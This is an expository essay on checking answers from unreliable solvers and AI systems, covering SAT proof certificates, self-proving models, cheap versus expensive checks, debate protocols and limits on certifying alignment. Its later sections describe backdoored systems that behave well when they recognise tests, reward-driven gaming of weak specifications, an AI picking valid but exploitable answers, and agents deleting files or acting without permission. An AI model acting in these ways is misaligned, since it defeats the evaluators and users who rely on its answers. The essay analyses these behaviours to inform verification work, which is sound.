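RAT steps can make the proofs much shorter because they allow new variables. Cook showed in 1976 how to use new variables for the pigeonhole formulas. His proof defines variables that describe an arrangement without the last pigeon and the last hole, where any other pigeon that was in the last hole moves to the last pigeon's hole. Repeating this eventually leaves two pigeons and one hole, which is impossible. The whole proof is polynomial in length in n.

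*Cutting-plane* proofs, which the VeriPB format supports, use inequalities instead of clauses. They can show in a few lines that 11 pigeons don't fit in 10 holes if each hole holds at most one pigeon. Adding up the inequalities for the pigeons, each of which is in at least one hole, gives at least 11 pairs of a pigeon and its hole. This contradicts the sum of the inequalities for the holes, which allows at most 10 pairs.

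A stronger format helps only if the solver finds the shorter proof, and it makes checking more complicated. Philipp's fast LRAT checker can test a proof's lines in parallel only if the proof has no RAT steps, and Czerner and colleagues say their protocol can't yet handle DRAT.

Some solvers use methods for which they can't write a proof. Schreiber notes that his parallel system can solve some formulas that are hard for resolution if it includes the solver Lingeling, which uses such methods. He left Lingeling out of his tests, so the checked version of his system can't solve some formulas that the unchecked version can.

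Nobody has found formulas that provably need exponentially long DRAT proofs. But unless NP = coNP, no format has short proofs for all unsatisfiable formulas, though a stronger format could have them for more formulas than DRAT does.

On formulas beyond this limit, the solver runs out of time or memory. This is an abstention, not an error, because the solver hasn't given an answer. It is also an abstention if the checker rejects a proof or doesn't finish, because the solver's "no" may still be right but is unconfirmed. In the zero-knowledge tests, for example, all 510 formulas were unsatisfiable, and the best setting certified 357 of them, a coverage of 70 per cent with no wrong answers.

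A solver with a proof checker therefore behaves like an errorless heuristic, as long as the trusted parts work. Better solvers and formats can raise its coverage on the formulas people care about, but the limit on coverage for efficient solvers still applies. A user who treats a timeout as a "no" loses the guarantee, since a satisfiable formula can also time out.

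## What follows for checking imperfect AI systems?

Like the fast SAT solvers of the earlier sections, a language model answers quickly and is right on many questions, but nobody can guarantee that it is right on a particular one. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes a student who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. He knows that the model scores 90 per cent on algebra benchmarks, but he can't tell from the score whether 42 is right. He could ask the model for an explanation, but it might give a convincing one for a wrong answer.

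The limits on efficient solvers also apply to AI systems, because a trained model is a program. If SAT has no efficient randomised algorithm, no efficient checker can soundly confirm all of an efficient model's answers about formulas, however well the model was trained. The methods for checking answers work for AI systems only where their assumptions hold. All of them need a precise statement of the question, and some also need a solver that behaves as a fixed function.

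### Models that prove their own answers

Amit and colleagues train a model to answer a question and then prove the answer to a verifier written by people. The verifier receives the question and the model's answer, then runs an interactive proof with the model. An honest prover can always get the right answer accepted, and no prover can get a wrong answer accepted with more than a small probability.

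These guarantees hold for every question and don't depend on the model. A model's *verifiability*, by contrast, is the probability that it proves its answer to a question x drawn from a given distribution. A model is *β-Self-Proving* if this probability is at least β. Because wrong answers pass with probability at most s, such a model must answer correctly with probability at least β − s on questions from that distribution.

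If the user's questions differ from those in training, the model may fail to prove most of its answers. The verifier still rejects wrong answers, so the user loses coverage but not soundness. A proof of execution would confirm only that a certain model produced an answer, not that the answer is correct.

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, which has a simple certificate. For 252 and 198 the answer is 18, and the prover can supply 4 and −5 as the certificate, because 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. The user confirms that 18 divides both 252 and 198. Any number that divides both must also divide 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, so no common divisor can be larger than 18. The wrong answer 9 also divides both numbers, but it has no such certificate, because adding and subtracting multiples of 252 and 198 always gives a multiple of 18.

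Their main training method, *Transcript Learning*, needs an honest prover that runs efficiently. This prover generates dialogues that the verifier accepts, and the model learns to follow each question with the right answer and then the prover's side of the dialogue. An annotated version adds intermediate steps of the calculation. The model had 6.7 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the numbers went up to 10,000:

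| Training | Right answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Annotated Transcript Learning | 98.6% | 96.7% |

On 10,000 questions, the model trained only on answers makes about 20 mistakes, and the user can't tell which answers are wrong. The annotated version makes about 140 mistakes but proves 9,670 of its answers. If the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, as with the certificate above, all 140 mistakes are among the 330 answers it didn't prove. Training for proofs made the model slightly less accurate but turned it into an errorless heuristic that covers 96.7 per cent of the questions.

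When there is no efficient honest prover, Amit and colleagues propose reinforcement learning. The model interacts with the verifier, and training makes the accepted dialogues more likely. This requires a model that already succeeds some of the time, because the verifier accepts or rejects only at the end of the dialogue. They suggest starting with Transcript Learning and then switching to reinforcement learning.

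Transcript Learning provably reaches an expected verifiability of at least 1 − ε if the model's agreement with the honest prover is a concave function of its parameters, which is not generally true of neural networks. The number of training steps needed is proportional to C²/ε², where C is the greatest number of tokens the prover sends, so doubling the length of the proofs would require up to four times as many steps.

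The experiment shows that a model can learn to produce certificates, but this task doesn't require a model, since Euclid's algorithm quickly finds both the divisor and the certificate. The theory covers every decision problem in PSPACE, including unsatisfiability, but training a model to prove formulas unsatisfiable would require example dialogues from an honest prover. As the earlier sections explain, that prover has to count solutions or start from a refutation, so there would be no efficient source of dialogues for the hardest formulas.

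### Mathematics with and without a machine-checked proof

Proof assistants such as Lean check every step of a proof written in a formal language. As Amit and colleagues point out, a model that writes Lean proofs fits the definition of a Self-Proving model. Its dialogue with the verifier is a single message containing the proof. The same verifier works for statements about prime numbers or geometry, so it covers far more questions than a verifier for one problem.

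Without such a verifier, a user who has several attempts by a model must choose between them on weaker evidence. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, tested the use of further model calls to make this choice. On hard problems from miniF2F, a collection of formally stated mathematics problems, a single attempt succeeded 19.5 per cent of the time. Choosing between several attempts this way raised the success rate to 25.0 per cent, although the gain may be due to chance (p = 0.064). At least one attempt was correct on 32.3 per cent of the problems.

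The selector in this experiment had no access to the final verifier. A user with a proof checker could run it on every attempt and keep any that passes, which would solve the full 32.3 per cent of problems. The user would also know that the other 67.7 per cent were still unproved. The selector, by contrast, always leaves some doubt about whether the attempt it picks is correct.

AI systems also contribute to proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) discloses that its authors used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 substantively for the proofs of some lower bounds in an appendix, and verified and refined these proofs themselves. A reader who doubts one of the proofs has to check it or trust the authors. For a proof in Lean, the reader would need to trust only Lean and the formal statement of the theorem, regardless of who or what wrote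 the proof.

An informal proof may be right, and a theorem may be true even if its proof has a gap, so a missing formal proof should count as an abstention, like a timeout in a SAT solver. Writing the formal version can take a lot of extra work, so mathematicians have to decide which results are worth formalizing.

### Systems that remember or recognise the test

Checks that compare the answers to related questions require the solver to be a fixed function, so its answers can't depend on earlier questions. A language model with earlier questions in its context doesn't meet this requirement. Starting a new session for every question helps, but only if the sessions share no files or other storage.

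Certificates and interactive proofs don't have this weakness. Amit and colleagues let each of the model's replies depend on the whole dialogue so far. Their soundness guarantee holds even against a prover that has the verifier's code and unlimited computing power, as long as the prover doesn't learn the verifier's coin flips in advance.

A test with planted instances is more vulnerable, because it uses the system's success on questions with known answers as evidence about other questions. Suppose a system is always right on questions it recognises as tests and wrong on 10 per cent of the rest. It would pass all of 1,400 recognisable tests. If its error rate were the same on all questions, this result would make a rate of 1 per cent or more very unlikely. But its error rate on the user's questions is 10 per cent, and more tests of the same kind would never reveal it.

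This can happen without any intention to deceive if test questions resemble the system's training data more closely than real questions do. It can also be deliberate. In its research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes *backdoors*, which make a system behave differently when its input contains a particular trigger. Such a system might behave as desired throughout training and evaluation and cause harm only after deployment. AISI notes that it may be impossible to detect a backdoor before the system receives the trigger, and asks when a defence is possible.

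The checker for graph isomorphism avoids the problem by shuffling its test graphs so that they look the same as copies of the user's graphs. Obfuscation might do the same for formulas. There is no obvious equivalent for questions in ordinary language, since rewording a question can change its meaning, and the new wording may still reveal where the question came from.

A certificate protects the user even against a backdoor, as long as the harm is a wrong answer. If a trigger makes the system print a wrong divisor, the certificate fails the check. If it instead makes the system omit the proof, the user gets no verified answer but doesn't accept a false one.

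### Checking the wrong statement

A checker can confirm only the statement it receives. Suppose a user asks an AI system for a program that sorts a list, with a proof that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always prints an empty list meets this requirement, and a proof checker would rightly accept the proof. The user forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

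A careful reader of the sorting requirement will probably notice the gap, but a timetable may have hundreds of rules, including some that the staff have never written down. Philipp found errors of this kind in the solver Sundance, where the proofs were valid but for a different problem from the one in the input.

Training can make such gaps matter more. If a system is rewarded whenever the verifier accepts, and an empty list is the easiest way to get accepted, then training favours the empty list. The soundness theorem doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees only that accepted answers agree with F, the function that the verifier's designers had in mind. Somebody has to read the specification and judge whether F is what the user wants.

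Many programming tasks use tests in place of a full specification. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, which has 500 tasks from software projects, a *patch* (a proposed change to the code) counts as correct if it passes tests that the system can't see. Because these tests cover a limited number of inputs, a patch can pass them all and still fail on an untested input. A sound patch can also fail if a test requires a detail missing from the task description. Scores on such benchmarks therefore measure agreement with the tests, and a user can rely on them only as far as the tests describe what the user wants.

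### Finished answers and single steps

AI systems often work in many steps, and detecting a bad step before the system finishes would save effort. Sunkaraneni and colleagues show that this can be hard even when the finished answer is easy to check.

It can be as hard as SAT to judge whether a single step by the system can still lead to a solution, even though anyone can test a finished assignment by substitution. For any formula ψ and new variable x0, the formula "x0 or ψ" has a solution, because setting x0 to true is enough. If the system's first step is to set x0 to false, what remains is ψ, so the step can still lead to a solution exactly when ψ is satisfiable.

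A critic that only sometimes detects bad steps would be no easier to build. Suppose an efficient critic never rejects a good step and rejects every bad step with probability at least 1 per cent. A single rejection would then prove that ψ is unsatisfiable, and the chance that 1,400 independent runs all miss a bad step would be below one in a million. The critic could therefore be used to decide in polynomial time whether any formula is satisfiable.

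This result applies to critics that must work for every possible step. A critic may still judge most steps in ordinary programming well, just as SAT solvers do well on many formulas from industry. But the fact that finished answers are easy to check doesn't show that a critic is reliable.

Choosing between finished answers is also difficult when the final check isn't available. On SWE-bench Verified, the small model GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0 per cent of the tasks in one attempt. When it made eight attempts at each task, at least one passed the hidden tests on 79.0 per cent of tasks. Sunkaraneni and colleagues used other model calls to criticise and compare the eight patches, and the selected patch passed on 76.4 per cent. Most of the remaining failures were tasks where none of the eight patches was correct, and doubling the attempts to 16 raised the share of tasks with at least one passing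 patch only to 79.2 per cent.

More attempts don't by themselves help anyone recognise the right one. Suppose one of 100 possible steps is bad, and a system suggests each step equally often. Almost every suggestion is good, but even a million suggestions don't reveal which step is bad. The selector, which chooses among the attempts, needs other evidence, such as a test, a type checker or knowledge of the project. In an experiment with a fixed set of patches from another model, giving the selector access to the project's code raised the success rate from 67.0 to 69.6 per cent.

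Selecting a patch this way improves results on average but doesn't guarantee that the user receives a correct one. Sunkaraneni and colleagues also found cases where the selector's choices were so weakly related to correctness that it did worse than no selection.

### Cheap checks and expensive ones

Users often have an unreliable check that takes little effort, such as another model's score, and a more reliable one that takes more effort, such as asking an expert. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies when to use each. It assumes that the expert's check gives the right verdict and the other gives a score W between 0 and 1.

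Suppose first that the score is *calibrated*, meaning that 80 per cent of the answers with a score of 0.8 are right, and likewise for other scores. Let a0 be the share of wrong answers overall and a1 the share of right ones. The user also chooses two weights, λ1 for accepting wrong answers and λ2 for rejecting right ones. Measured in units of one expensive check, the user then has three options for each answer:

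- Pay for the expensive check, at a cost of 1.
- Accept the answer without it, at an expected cost of λ1(1 − W)/a0.
- Reject the answer without it, at an expected cost of λ2W/a1.

The best policy picks the option with the lowest expected loss, which gives two score thresholds. If half the answers are right, λ1 is 5 and λ2 is 2, then accepting an answer with score W has an expected loss of 10(1 − W) and rejecting it has an expected loss of 4W, compared with 1 for the expensive check. The best policy is then to accept answers with scores above 0.9, reject those below 0.25, and run the expensive check on the rest. Even a calibrated score is useless if it is 0.5 for every answer, because the user then has to run the expensive check on all of them.

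Real scores may not be calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues also give an algorithm that adjusts the two thresholds as it runs. It occasionally sends an answer with a very high or very low score to the resource-intensive check, because its mistakes on such answers would otherwise go undetected. The algorithm keeps the share of wrong answers that it accepts close to a chosen target, whatever questions arrive and however bad the score is. The allowed excess over the target shrinks as the number of wrong answers grows.

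They tested the algorithm on small Sudoku puzzles, which a language model filled in one digit at a time. Using the resource-intensive check on every digit solved 44.2 per cent of the puzzles and took 5.32 such checks per puzzle. The algorithm solved 43.1 per cent with 2.87 of these checks, and the lighter check alone solved 33.6 per cent. The reduction in checks was smaller on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, where the scores were less informative. The algorithm solved 60 per cent of these problems with 2 resource-intensive checks per problem, compared with 63.5 per cent with 2.8.

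Kiyani and colleagues point out that their guarantee is an average over all rounds. With a target of 1 per cent, about 100 of every 10,000 wrong answers are accepted, and all 100 could concern the same unusual type of question, in which case the guarantee would not protect a user who asks one. A program checker or a certificate bounds the probability of accepting a wrong answer for each question separately, which makes it more suitable when a single mistake would do serious harm.

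Asking the judge several times doesn't close this gap. In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), Lu considers a randomised judge that accepts right answers with probability at least 2/3 and wrong ones with probability at most 1/3. The majority verdict of N independent runs is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18), so 249 runs are enough for an error below one in a million. But nobody has shown that a language model acting as a judge has this property on every answer, and its runs aren't independent in the required sense. If an argument misleads the model once, it may do so in all 249 runs. Lu notes that repeated agreement isn't evidence that the judge met the condition.

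### Questions that depend on human judgment

Many tasks have no formal statement to check. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the example of a long legal contract written by a language model. Whether the contract is correct depends on how a lawyer would judge each passage, and having a lawyer read all of it is expensive. They model such tasks as computations that can query an oracle, which here stands for the lawyer.

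Standard interactive proofs don't work for these computations, because the sumcheck protocol turns a formula into a polynomial and nobody can write a lawyer's judgment as a formula. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient single-prover protocol covers all computations of this type. If the result depends on all of the oracle's answers and they are unpredictable, the verifier has to check every one.

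Chen and colleagues found protocols for *robust* computations, whose result stays the same if up to a share ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose a system has to report whether most of 10,000 customer reviews are favourable, and 60 per cent of them are. It must misjudge at least 1,000 reviews to reach the wrong conclusion. If it does so after fixing all its judgments in advance, a person who reads 140 randomly chosen reviews will find a false judgment with probability above 99.9999 per cent. The protocols use interactive proofs to confirm the rest of the computation, such as the final count. In the version sound against efficient provers, the number of questions to the oracle is proportional to 1/ε.

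Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement, since human judgment is unreliable anyway, and that many tasks could become robust if several people answered each question. This doesn't seem to work for a contract in which every passage has to be right. Suppose there are 500 passages and three lawyers judge each one. Changing two of the 1,500 judgments is enough to change the majority on one passage, and therefore the verdict on the contract. More lawyers don't help, because the share of judgments that must change stays near 1 in 1,000. The verifier would need about 1,000 judgments, more than if a lawyer simply read every passage once. (This calculation follows from the definition of robustness and isn't a result from the paper.)

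Another option when no certificate exists is *debate*, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers and a person judges. In the contract example, one system could claim that passage 312 is faulty, so the judge would need to read only that passage. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018 and showed that debaters with unlimited computing power could settle any question in PSPACE, even when the computation uses an oracle. But as Chen and colleagues stress, the two systems must be about equally capable, and one of them must argue for the truth. A dishonest debater can also present a long argument whose flaw is very hard to find, which is known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

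*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) introduces a protocol to address this problem. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. According to AISI, the theorem about this protocol shows that the prover's claims are correct most of the time if neither system can gain by changing its strategy. But the estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and the proof that a suitable estimator exists relies on an algorithm that takes exponential time.

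AISI considers all existing debate protocols insufficient in some way, and in its agenda it asks complexity theorists to improve them or prove limits. It wants methods to detect when an AI system supports a claim with arguments that seem independent but share a mistaken assumption. It also asks for a definition of honesty weaker than correctness, so that a debate could at least produce the system's best guess when nobody can establish the right answer.

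The agenda also covers *heuristic arguments*. These are informal arguments about a mathematical object, such as a trained network, but a computer could still check them. Such an argument might give an estimate of the probability of a rare failure without proving that it can't happen. AISI also asks for problems where a weak verifier and a strong prover provably can't guarantee safety, so developers would know where not to rely on this approach.

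### Which impossibility results apply to one answer?

An AI system is *aligned* if it behaves as it should. Agarwal (2026), an independent researcher, claims in the preprint *No Certificate for Alignment* that no procedure for certifying alignment can have all three of these properties for systems with unlimited possible inputs: it never certifies a misaligned system, it certifies every aligned one, and it runs in polynomial time.

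One of the two arguments is about computation. Deciding whether a neural network ever violates a given property is NP-hard. A single bad input proves that the network violates the property, but a claim that no bad input exists may have no short proof, just like a SAT solver's answer that a formula is unsatisfiable. For systems that can carry out arbitrary computations, no algorithm can always decide the question. Agarwal acknowledges that this stronger result doesn't apply to deployed language models, because they have limited context and numerical precision.

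The other argument is that test results may not show whether a system is aligned. Suppose a system takes inputs between 0 and 1, prints 1 for every input above a threshold and 0 otherwise, and counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those numbers. If no test input falls in that range, both systems pass the same tests, although only the first is aligned.

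This second argument covers verifiers that only run the system on inputs. Someone who can read the threshold in the system's code can immediately compare it with 0.05. The argument therefore doesn't rule out methods that examine a system's parameters, although the first argument suggests these methods will be slow or incomplete for large networks.

Agarwal also describes a small experiment on what remains possible. The task was to certify that a network with 32 hidden units gave an output of at least 0.5 everywhere in a square of inputs. A fast, sound method succeeded for regions of up to 49 per cent of the square. For a region of 64 per cent it was inconclusive, which is an abstention rather than an error.

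None of this prevents a user from checking one answer. A network may behave terribly on some input that nobody has tried and still produce a correct divisor with a valid certificate today. The other negative results in this section do concern single cases, but each has a limited scope:

| Negative result | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal on alignment | fast certification of every aligned system on all inputs | checking one answer, or a limited set of inputs |
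| Sunkaraneni and colleagues on steps | an efficient critic that works for every single step | checking finished answers, and judging most ordinary steps |
| Barbara, Chiesa and Guan on oracles | an efficient proof for every computation that uses an oracle | robust computations, and debate |

### How much can checking single answers achieve?

The main argument for checking answers one at a time is that it works even if nobody understands the system, as with the SAT solvers that a language model had rewritten. If models get better at producing certificates, the checker can confirm more answers without becoming less sound.

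A checker can also make an unreliable system more productive. Lu measured this with a simple search program that had to repair small logical programs with eight inputs. There were 2,187 possible targets, and the search program got information about its target only from the checker. When the checker just rejected wrong candidates, the search needed 1,094 checks on average. When the checker also returned an input on which the candidate was wrong, the search could skip every candidate that failed on the same input, and the average fell to 10.42 checks.

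With or without feedback, the search program could eventually reach the same 2,187 targets, so feedback only made the search faster. When the program was allowed to change only some parts of the code, it could reach just 81 of these targets, again with or without feedback. A higher benchmark score can come from a faster search or wider permissions, so it doesn't by itself show that a system can now get answers accepted on tasks where this was impossible before.

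The argument against relying on such checks is that they cover too little of what people use AI systems for. Advice, negotiation and research planning rarely have a precise definition of a correct result. When only a small part of a task has one, checking that part may make users too confident in the whole result.

Even a correct answer can cause harm if the system can choose among many. AISI calls this the *exploitable search problem*. Thousands of programs might meet the same specification and pass the check, and a system could consistently pick ones that leave an opening for a later attack. Requiring the answer to have a particular hash value would leave the system fewer answers to choose from, but AISI points out that if the answer is text, the system could change the wording until the hash fits.

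When an AI system acts on its own, checking its final answer doesn't cover what it did along the way. An agent might find a valid refutation of a formula but delete files or use a computer without permission while searching for it. To prevent such actions, developers have to restrict what the agent can do, for example by running it without network access.

These objections limit where the method applies, but they don't weaken its guarantee where it does apply. The method works best for tasks such as scheduling, circuit design or formal mathematics, where a user can check the result before relying on it. If an agent sends an email or makes a payment by mistake, a check afterwards can reveal the mistake but can't undo it. The user would have to check each action against rules for what is acceptable before the agent carries it out, which is only possible if someone can write those rules in advance.
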